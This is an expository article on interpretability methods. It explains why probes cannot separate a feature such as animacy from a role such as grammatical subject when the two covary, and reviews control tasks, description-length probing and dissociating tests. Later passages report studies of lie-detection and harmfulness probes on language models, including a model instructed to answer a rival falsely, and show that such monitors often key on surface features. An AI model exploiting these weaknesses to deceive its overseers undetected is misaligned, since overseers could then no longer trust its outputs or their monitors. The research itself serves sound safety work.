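# Telling features from roles in internal representations: why probes fail when the two covary, and how dissociating tests separate them

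## Background: recordings, probes, features and roles

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks both look for representations, which are patterns of activity in a brain or a network that carry information about some property of the input or the task. To find one, they present many inputs, record the activity that each evokes, and test whether the activity varies with the property of interest, such as the tilt of a line or the grammatical role of a noun. If two properties covary, meaning that they change together across the inputs, activity that varies with one will also vary with the other, and researchers cannot tell from the experiment which property the activity represents.

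Neuroscientists have long faced this difficulty. It now matters in practice in AI, where researchers train classifiers on the internal activity of language models to catch harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) questions whether such classifiers detect harmfulness or only surface patterns in the text.

### What researchers measure

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Experimenters detect spikes with an electrode placed close to the cell, and they usually measure a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. With many electrodes, they can record many firing rates at once. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes the response of *n* neurons as a single point in an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Stimuli that evoke similar patterns of activity lie close together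 in that space. Functional MRI data can be described in the same way, but more coarsely, because each axis is a voxel, a small block of tissue that contains a great many neurons.

Recordings of this kind have become large. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues inserted 699 electrode arrays into the brains of 139 mice, across 279 brain areas. Sorting software separated the signals into 621,733 units, some of which mix several neurons, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated cells. Much of the analysis starts from the number of spikes each cell fires in a short window, such as the 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. The hardware keeps improving, and in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once.

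An artificial neural network consists of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part maps an input *s* to an activation vector *h*(*s*), a list of *d* real numbers, and the upper part maps *h*(*s*) to the output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, this vector usually comes from the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text. The residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its contribution, so a word has a different vector at each layer. A pattern of neural firing rates is also a list of numbers, but electrodes sample only a small fraction of the cells, whereas a researcher can read the whole activation vector exactly.

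Many machine-learning papers call any such vector a representation. Harding uses the word in a stricter sense, in which saying that a network represents a property helps explain what the network does. Only claims in this stricter sense need evidence.

### Tuning curves and probes

The older way to argue that neural activity represents a property is to study one neuron at a time. An experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, averages the firing rate at each value, and plots the result as a tuning curve. The curve estimates *f*(θ) = E[*r* | θ], the expected response *r* when the property has the value θ. In the classic case, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed edges to cats and found that the firing of many cells in the primary visual cortex depended on the edge's orientation. A bell-shaped curve describes this dependence well, and its peak marks the neuron's preferred orientation.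 A flat curve would mean that the response is uninformative about orientation.

Even a well-tuned neuron responds equally to two edges tilted from its preferred orientation by the same angle in opposite directions, so telling them apart takes several neurons with different peaks. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider tuning curves a useful first description but caution against treating them as the mechanism, since a neuron's firing also depends on context and on the internal state of the surrounding network. The more important limit here is that a tuning curve plots the response against a property the experimenter chose, so it can't show whether the neuron responded to that property or to something that changed along with it.

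A probe uses the whole pattern of activations at once. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, define it as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of target properties, which the researcher specifies independently of the system. In nearly all work on networks, the probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Neuroscientists, who had the idea first, call it a decoder when they apply it to brain activity, and they also use "probe" to mean an electrode array. An encoder does the reverse and predicts the activity from the property.

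The simplest probe is linear. For an activation vector *h*, it computes the score *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights, one per activation, and *b* is a constant. A score above zero might mean "subject" and a score below zero "object". Geometrically, the probe projects every activation vector onto a single axis and divides that axis at one point. To train the probe, the researcher adjusts *w* and *b* to make as few errors as possible on labelled examples, leaving the network under study unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

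The probe is kept simple because a powerful enough classifier could compute the answer itself. Ivanova and colleagues recall the neuroscientists' phrase "decoding from the retina". A sophisticated model might identify objects from retinal activity, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. A linear probe roughly approximates what a single downstream neuron or layer could read off directly. The analogy is imperfect because downstream processing is often nonlinear, and many researchers use probes with a small hidden layer instead.

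A good probe score supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the probe as a function *g* from the activations at layer *l* to a property *z*, and points out that its measured performance depends on *g* and the labelled dataset as well as on the network. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, explains that a probing experiment tests whether a specified family of functions, trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, can predict the property from the activations on held-out examples, and do so better than from a baseline representation. Held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so two properties that go together in the training examples also go together in the held-out ones.

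### Features and roles

Many authors, including Ivanova and colleagues, call any target property a feature. We use the word more narrowly here because it makes the problem easier to state. A feature is a property that an item has in itself, such as a chef being animate or a disc on a game board being black. A role is the part that the item plays in a situation, such as being the doer of an action or being the current player's disc, and it can change from one situation to the next while the feature stays the same.

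The standard example comes from grammar. A transitive clause has a verb with both a subject and an object, as in "The chef chopped the onion", where *chef* has the role of subject and *onion* the role of object. The subject is usually the doer, but in the passive clause "The onion was chopped by the chef", the subject is the onion, which undergoes the chopping. For that reason, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) excluded passive clauses when they collected subjects and objects for their probes in *Deep Subjecthood*.

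English marks subject and object by word order, but a reader given only the words *chopped*, *chef* and *onion* could still guess who did what. Animate nouns tend to be subjects and inanimate nouns tend to be objects, so animacy, a feature of the noun, is a good hint about its role. Readers need word order only when a sentence goes against that hint, as in "The onion chopped the chef", which is absurd but grammatical.

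*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) describes a typical set-up for testing whether a language model represents grammatical role. The researchers passed sentences from annotated text collections through BERT, an early Google language model that is small by today's standards, and took the activation vector for each noun that was the subject or object of a transitive verb. At each layer of the model, a separate probe with one hidden layer of 64 units learned to tell subjects from objects using 864 vectors of each kind.

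If a probe of this sort scores well on ordinary sentences, it may have found activity that marks subjects, but it may equally have found activity that marks living things. BERT could mark *chef* as a living thing from the word alone, without analyzing the sentence, because the word refers to a person wherever it appears. Training the probe on the labels "subject" and "object" does not determine which regularity in the activations it will use to reproduce them.

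### Four kinds of evidence for a representation

The value of a probe's score as evidence depends on what a claim of representation requires. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer for such claims into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They write *s* for the property of interest, *r* for the neural response and *n* for any other property. Their analysis relies mainly on two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*x*) measures the uncertainty about *x*, and the mutual information *I*(*x*; *y*) measures how much knowing *y* reduces that uncertainty.

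Sensitivity is *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the property *s* that the response *r* removes. If an observer can use activations to tell subjects from objects without error, the activations' sensitivity to grammatical role is 1.

Specificity has the same numerator but divides by the entropy of the response, *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*). It measures how much of the variation in the activity the property accounts for. A layer could be fully sensitive to grammatical role and have low specificity, because most of the variation in its activations reflects the identity of the word or the topic of the sentence. (The two terms have different meanings in medical testing.)

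Invariance concerns the other property, *n*. Pohl and colleagues define it as 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*), where the vertical bar means "given that *s* is known". The value is 1 when *n* makes no difference to the response once *s* is fixed. Activity that represents subjects invariantly to animacy would not depend on whether the subject was a chef or an onion.

Internal activity is functional only if the rest of the system uses the information it carries. Correlations alone cannot establish this causal claim. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activity and observes whether behaviour changes as predicted.

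Harding's criteria for language models overlap with these. Activations must carry information about a property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. Harding adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, since otherwise a representation could not help explain the model's mistakes.

Standard probing mainly measures sensitivity. According to Pohl and colleagues, decoding accuracy is the most common measure of it, though strictly it gives a lower bound, because a better decoder might extract more. They use apples to show how sensitivity can mislead. Suppose an experimenter looks for brain activity that represents ripeness and uses a variety in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not. Activity that represents only colour will be sensitive to ripeness. The experimenter can predict ripeness from that activity, but would be wrong to conclude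 that the activity represents ripeness. Testing a variety that may stay green when ripe would expose the mistake. The experimenter could then compute the sensitivity conditional on colour, *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*), which measures how well the activity distinguishes ripe from unripe apples of the same colour.

The mouse recordings have the same problem. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Trained mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials, so the side of the patch predicted the direction of the turn about four times in five. Meshulam and colleagues state that their decoder, which treats each variable separately, does not separate the effects of the two. They pair it with a test on single neurons that compares trials differing in only one variable.

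### The grid of feature and role

Two values of the feature and two values of the role make four combinations, or cells. The two cells with the usual pairings of feature and role are the matched cells, and the other two are the conflict cells. Papadimitriou and colleagues make much the same distinction between "prototypical" and "non-prototypical" uses of a noun.

Real text fills the cells of the grid unevenly. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) sorted the English clauses from four versions of an experiment by the animacy of their subjects and objects. They counted 436 clauses with an animate subject and an inanimate object, 88 with two animate nouns, 48 with an inanimate subject and an animate object, and 518 with two inanimate nouns. Counting each noun separately gives the totals in the grid.

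| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| **Animate noun** | Matched: *chef* in "The chef chopped the onion" (524 nouns) | Conflict: *chef* in "The onion chopped the chef" (136 nouns) |
| **Inanimate noun** | Conflict: *onion* in "The onion chopped the chef" (566 nouns) | Matched: *onion* in "The chef chopped the onion" (954 nouns) |

The pairing is only a tendency. About 79% of the animate nouns are subjects, and about 63% of the inanimate nouns are objects. Inanimate subjects slightly outnumber animate ones, mostly because of clauses such as "alternatives do not have requirements", where one noun falls in a matched cell and the other in a conflict cell. Only 48 of the 1,090 clauses, such as "shops have owners", have both nouns in conflict cells. Mahowald and colleagues also left out clauses with pronouns, which were the large majority of their original sample. Since *I* and *we* nearly always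 refer to people, the link between animacy and subjecthood is probably stronger in running text than in the grid.

A standard test set samples the cells in roughly the proportions in which they occur, so its average score depends mostly on matched items. A detector of animacy and a detector of subjects give the same output for every matched item and differ only on conflict items. For *onion* in "The onion chopped the chef", the animacy detector outputs "object" and the subject detector outputs "subject". Experimenters who want to separate two properties therefore often choose stimuli that are unrepresentative of the natural world. Research on how brains represent number, for example, uses displays in which the number of items, their size and their spacing vary as independently as possible.

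## Why a test set with covarying factors cannot decide between two encodings

The need for unusual stimuli is clearest when feature and role go together on every item. Suppose that every animate noun in a test set is a subject and every inanimate noun is an object. If one researcher probes for role, labeling subjects 1 and objects 0, and another probes for animacy, labeling animate nouns 1 and inanimate nouns 0, they will give every activation vector the same label.

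### Identical labels

A training procedure *T*, with its random seed fixed, takes activations *A* and a set of labels as inputs. If the feature labels *x* and the role labels *z* are the same on every item, then *T*(*A*, *x*) = *T*(*A*, *z*). Training on either set of labels therefore produces the same probe, and its accuracy is the same whichever set it is scored against.

Significance tests cannot decide between the two encodings. A permutation test, for example, retrains the probe on many shuffled copies of the labels and counts how often it does as well as on the real ones. If the feature and role labels are identical, their shuffled copies are too, so both get the same *p*-value. Researchers can switch to another layer, a larger probe or a different score, but the results for both sets of labels will change together. Any result is equally probable under either encoding, so it gives no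 reason to prefer one.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can mislead. In his experiment, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites on rival trials but identical on ally trials, so a "truth probe" trained only on ally trials is equally a "prescribed-answer probe".

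Jayabahu scored the probes on rival trials by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random trial with label 1 above a random trial with label 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. For a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that answered the rival falsely every time, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the truth and therefore 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, although someone who relied on the name "truth probe" might have concluded from the ally-trained probe's score that the model no longer represented the truth. The jointly trained probes had about twice as many training examples and may have read a retained copy of the bit from the prompt, so their result shows only that the information was still in the activations.

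A test set has the same problem when two factors have identical labels. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected true answers from language models under an ordinary assistant prompt, and false answers under prompts that cast the model as a persona such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On this set, a detector of false answers and a detector of persona prompts would get the same score. Two lie-detection probes from earlier work did almost equally well on it, with AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.906 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, the first probe fell to 0.328 and the second stayed at 0.901. This change also made the true answers less likely and meant that they contradicted the prompt's instruction, so the fall does not prove that the first probe had been detecting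 the persona prompt, but it does show a very large difference between the probes that the original test set had hidden.

### When the factors mostly agree

In most datasets, the usual pairing of animate nouns with subjects and inanimate nouns with objects has exceptions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 nouns, half of them subjects and half objects, of which 900 follow this pairing and 100 break it. One network's activations mark animacy perfectly but carry no other information about role, so the best a probe can do is label every animate noun "subject" and every inanimate noun "object". A second network's activations mark role and carry no information about animacy, but the probe misreads role 10% of the time for every combination of animacy and role.

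| | 900 matched nouns | 100 conflict nouns | All 1,000 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect animacy encoding** | 900 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 900 correct (90%) |
| **Role encoding read with 10% error** | 810 correct (90%) | 90 correct (90%) | 900 correct (90%) |

Both probes find subjects with 90% accuracy. The conflict nouns separate them completely, but they make up only a tenth of the average.

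An overall score is sometimes useful. A pure animacy detector cannot exceed 90% on this set, so a score reliably above that would show that the activations carry more than animacy. The extra information need not be role, however. A probe that could identify individual words might learn that *company*, though inanimate, is often a subject, and score a few points higher without any information about the particular sentence.

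### The cost of estimating two effects at once

Instead of scoring the conflict items separately, a researcher could try to estimate the effects of feature and role together. Let *y* be the activity of one neuron or one unit of a network, measured from its average. Code animate as *x* = +1 and inanimate as *x* = −1, and code subject as *z* = +1 and object as *z* = −1. If the two effects simply add, then

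*y* = α*x* + β*z* + noise,

where α is the effect of animacy, β is the effect of role, and the noise has variance σ².

On a matched item *x* = *z*, so the activity is ±(α + β) plus noise. However many matched items there are, they reveal only the sum of the effects. On a conflict item *x* = −*z*, so the activity is ±(α − β) plus noise, which reveals only the difference. Of *n* items, let a proportion *p* be matched. The *np* matched items estimate the sum with variance σ²/(*np*), and the *n*(1 − *p*) conflict items estimate the difference with variance σ²/(*n*(1 − *p*)). Since α is half of the sum plus half of the difference, the variance of its estimate is

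¼ [σ²/(*np*) + σ²/(*n*(1 − *p*))] = σ² / (4*np*(1 − *p*)).

The estimate of β has the same variance. When both factors are balanced, meaning each value occurs equally often, their correlation is *r* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Then 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *r*², so the variance is σ²/*n* times the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *r*²).

| Agreement *p* | Correlation *r* | Variance multiplied by | Items needed to match 1,000 uncorrelated items |
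|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.8 | about 2,800 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 | about 25,000 |
| 100% | 1 | no finite value | no number is enough |

If two factors agree on 99% of 1,000 items, they conflict on only ten, and the estimate of the difference between the two encodings depends entirely on those ten. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) relates the activations to several properties at once to control for correlations among them, but it has the same problem when the properties are strongly correlated.

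The English clauses in the grid above are far from this extreme. About 68% of the 2,180 nouns fall in matched cells, and the correlation between animacy and role is about 0.39, which raises the variance by only 18%. A researcher could separate the two effects quite well with data like these, but reporting only overall accuracy discards the information needed to do so.

### More data and held-out accuracy

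More data of the same kind reduces random error. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point with 1,000 nouns and about a tenth of a point with 100,000. Both encodings in the example would still score 90%. The larger set would contain 10,000 conflict nouns, but they help only if the researcher scores or models them separately. If the pairing has no exceptions, more data of the same kind adds no conflict nouns.

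Testing on held-out examples guards against overfitting to the training examples, but not against a pairing of factors that recurs in the held-out ones. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on activations from the version of the prompt under test and the other on activations from a reference version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 as a truth detector and the second had 0.986.

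Held-out items can also repeat items from the training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets commonly used to probe for grammatical knowledge. In one part-of-speech dataset, a probe could classify 97% of the test items by looking up the label of the same item in the training data. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), the figure was 32%. Belinkov had noted two years earlier that researchers had hardly studied how a probing dataset's composition affects the results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing probes on data from outside the training distribution that varies along dimensions relevant to the task.

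### Untrained-network baselines

A probe may succeed because the input already contains the answer in an easily readable form. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such baselines can be strong. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.0% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on ELMo's word embeddings passed through untrained layers.

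Recent work uses this baseline more systematically. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares each probe with probes on 100 random reinitialisations of the network, which gives a distribution of scores to test against. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes on an untrained network predicted every molecular property tested almost as well as probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained network scored 0.586. If probes do better on a language model than on a network with random transformer layers, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that the model acquired information about semantic roles in training.

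Beating such a baseline shows that training made something useful to the probe easier to read, but not what it was. A network trained on text could learn which words name living things or which nouns are subjects, and either would raise the score. The comparison is somewhat stricter when the baseline keeps the trained word embeddings, because the probe may then read animacy from the baseline too. But the trained layers above the embeddings could still make animacy easier to read, which would raise the score without any representation of role.

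### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag from the usual 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary pairings, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

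Probes with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point.

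High selectivity makes memorisation by the probe an unlikely explanation of its score, but it does not distinguish animacy from role. For the 1,000 nouns, a control task would assign "subject" or "object" to each word at random. These labels are unrelated to both animacy and role, so a probe would score about 50% on the control task whether the activations mark only animacy or only role. On the real task it would score 90% in either case, so selectivity would be about 40 points for both encodings.

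Researchers still rely on control tasks, and sometimes infer too much from them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property itself, which doesn't follow if a covarying property could produce the same selectivity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses the method for its original purpose. Its probes seemed able to predict the colours of objects from six language models, but the control probes did as well or better. On one model, for example, probes scored 0.82 with the real labels and 0.88 with random ones. The paper therefore rejected all six apparent successes.

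Other work questions the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task quite unlike natural language, where *love* can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for such a task would only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe learned the random tags with 74% accuracy, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses no control task because its training and test data share no words. This split prevents a probe from looking up a memorised label, but a probe that learned to detect animacy from other nouns can still label *chef* "subject" and *onion* "object" when both words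 appear only in the test data.

### Description-length probing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability *q* to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ *q* bits, so confident correct predictions take few bits and confident errors take many.

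In one version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, using log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. They repeat this, retraining on everything sent so far, until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is small if the probe learns the labels from few examples. Another version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

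The method separates real from random labels much more clearly than accuracy does. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the description length, including the probe's weights, was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags still had the longer description, at 267 kilobits against 163.

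If the feature and role labels are identical, so are their description lengths. If they covary only partially, description length still may not favour the right encoding. In the 1,000-noun example, suppose a probe is right 90% of the time and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9. The labels then take 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits per noun. That is about 470 bits for the set under either encoding, compared with 1,000 bits if Bob had no activations. The rest of the description length depends on how easily the probe can learn each property. If animacy is easier to learn, the animacy encoding will give the shorter description of the *role* labels.

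Researchers still use description length; *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), for instance, uses it to study gender information. Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that it is inherently better than ordinary probing. When they removed the test items that a probe could classify by lookup, accuracy fell more for untrained networks than for trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, and simple probes were enough to show this. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, observes that control tasks address memorisation by the probe, while description length addresses the effort the probe needs. A covarying property is a separate problem, because a probe can read it easily without memorising anything.

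### Controls for a named rival

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts these safeguards to probes that predict success from activations taken at different points in a model's written reasoning. Success rates may differ from point to point, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps position exactly as predictive but removes the link between each label and its question. A probe that clearly beats this control must be using more than position.

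The nuisance factor may also lie in the text. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, warns that a probe trained to separate two sets of items will use anything that separates them, and requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that a researcher can build from the items' surface differences. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly counts only the amount by which a probe beats a classifier given features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords.

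These controls work only if the researcher identifies the right rival property and has items on which it differs from the target property. If position determined success on every item, all labels at a given position would be the same, and shuffling labels within each position would change nothing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* describes a benchmark design with nearly this problem. A model tends to answer easy questions about events before its training cutoff correctly and questions about later events incorrectly, so a probe for correct answers is in effect a probe for dates. The paper's benchmark separates correctness from date by adding obscure questions about events before the cutoff, which the model also gets wrong.

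## Which factor a probe learns when the two covary in its training data

If feature and role agree on every training item, the labels do not distinguish between them. Training still produces a particular probe, and that probe assigns a definite label to every item on which feature and role conflict. Which label it assigns depends largely on how strongly the network encodes each factor.

### The more strongly encoded factor wins

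Suppose a network's activation vector for a noun is

*h* = *a f u* + *b r v*,

where *f* is +1 for animate nouns and −1 for inanimate ones, and *r* is +1 for subjects and −1 for objects. The directions *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1. The positive numbers *a* and *b* are the strengths with which the network encodes animacy and role. These activations contain the role in full: *v*·*h* = *br*, so a probe pointing along *v* would label every subject and object correctly.

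Now suppose a researcher trains a role probe on the matched cells alone. The simplest kind is a difference-of-means probe. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compute it by subtracting the mean activation of one class from the mean activation of the other, and they score an item by projecting its activation onto the result. Here the animate subjects lie at *au* + *bv* and the inanimate objects at −(*au* + *bv*), so the probe points along *au* + *bv*. For an animate object, with *f* = +1 and *r* = −1, its output is

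(*au* + *bv*)·(*au* − *bv*) = *a*² − *b*².

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the outputs for the four cells are as follows.

| Noun | Output | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|
| Animate subject (matched) | *a*² + *b*² = 5 | Subject (right) |
| Inanimate object (matched) | −(*a*² + *b*²) = −5 | Object (right) |
| Animate object (conflict) | *a*² − *b*² = 3 | Subject (wrong) |
| Inanimate subject (conflict) | −(*a*² − *b*²) = −3 | Object (wrong) |

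The probe labels every noun by its animacy, although a different probe could read the role perfectly from the same activations. The strengths are squared because each one appears in both the probe's weights and the activation, so a factor encoded twice as strongly has four times the influence. If *b* were larger than *a*, the same procedure would produce a probe that labeled nouns by role.

Noise changes these results only a little. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, a probe along *v* would classify the role correctly 97.7% of the time, and the probe trained on matched cells would label 99.6% of conflict nouns by animacy.

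Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. If a linear boundary can separate the classes and the penalty on large weights is small, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the classes. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use this connection to show that such probes favour directions in which the activations vary most. In the noiseless example, the max-margin probe also points along *au* + *bv*, so it makes the same mistakes.

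### How strongly networks encode easy and hard properties

When the two factors are balanced and independent, animacy contributes variance *a*² to the activations and role contributes *b*². Researchers can estimate both from a suitable set of items, and they have found large differences between them in some networks.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent properties of a 32-bit string. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to output both without error on held-out strings, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard property only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues,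 2025). In the notation above, this tenfold difference in variance means that *a* is about 3.2 times *b*.

The networks used the hard property despite its low variance. The researchers could reverse the networks' answers about it by shifting the activations along its direction, without affecting the answers about the easy property. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy property.

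They then trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using a label that both properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two properties about equally when each predicted the label only weakly, but strongly favoured the easy property when both were highly predictive. Linear and nonlinear classifiers behaved alike, so a more flexible probe would not have solved the problem.

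A role is often harder to compute than a feature because it depends on how an item relates to others. In one experiment with images of three objects, networks at first encoded the properties of a single object more strongly than whether the other two objects matched, although the difference had nearly disappeared by the last hidden layer. But easier properties do not always dominate. Some image networks encoded shape more strongly than colour, even though they had learned colour faster, and in some transformers sentence structure dominated at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input. Researchers cannot assume that a probe will learn the feature rather than the role.

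### Ranking features by strength

A study from August 2026 measured these preferences for 37 properties of text, including its language, its emotional tone and whether it contains lies. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. For each pair of properties, the study trained classifiers on two opposite cells of a 2 × 2 grid, such as Spanish code and English prose. The classifiers then labelled passages from the other two cells, Spanish prose and English code. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed a complete grid, and training on each diagonal in turn gave 1,326 contests.

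The author scored each contest by the classifier's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds it gave one label over the other. Averaged over the two test cells, a positive score meant that the classifier followed property A, and a negative score meant that it followed property B. The author then fitted a single strength *s* to each property so that

score(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B).

Chess ratings work in the same way, with one number for each player and the difference between two numbers predicting the result of a game. To test the model, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. For probes, these predictions accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.85) and identified the winning property in 96.5% of pairs. The author also tested fine-tuned classifiers, made by further training the language model itself to give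 the labels. For these, the predictions had an R² of 0.74 and identified the winning property in 92.4% of pairs.

The calculation above suggests why one number per property is enough. On a conflict item the probe's output is *a*² − *b*², which is the difference between the two properties' strengths if strength is the squared distance a property moves the activations. In the study, how strongly a probe favored one property over another closely followed the difference in mean activation between passages with and without each property. The link was much weaker for fine-tuned classifiers. The calculation also implies that reversing the pairing in the training data should not change which property wins, and almost all the exceptions in the study came from fine-tuned classifiers.

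Properties that alter a whole passage, such as its language or the use of leetspeak (replacing letters with digits), ranked near the top. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Most of these were weak at every layer, though harmfulness rose somewhat in the middle layers. Because lying ranks low, a probe will probably learn tone or format instead if lies in the training data nearly always come with a particular tone or format. The low rank doesn't show that the model fails to represent lying.

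Published deception probes seem to respond to surface features that accompany deception. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence used in research on AI misbehaviour, describes tests of such probes on honest text that shared these features. The probes often had high false-alarm rates, including on harmless sarcasm and recitation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany it.

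The strength study also tested stating the wanted property in a prompt, such as by asking the model to judge a passage only by how many specific figures it contained. This moved most fine-tuned classifiers toward the named property but barely moved the probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced the activations they read. The instruction changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the passage. Making the weaker property more extreme also had little effect on the probes, reversing the probe's preference only once across all 663 pairs. For instance, a probe trained on passages that paired truth with emotional language could still sort by tone when every sentence in a passage was an outrageous lie.

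An AI system ran most of the experiments. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The greatest concern was the data, because one Claude model wrote most of the passages, another checked their labels, and the author only spot-checked the results. The probe ranking was almost the same in four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but this comparison tests the choice of model more than the quality of the passages, so it does little to settle the concern about the data.

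### Correlated features when the role alone is enough

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can still rely on the feature even when the training data includes conflict items and the role alone classifies every item correctly.

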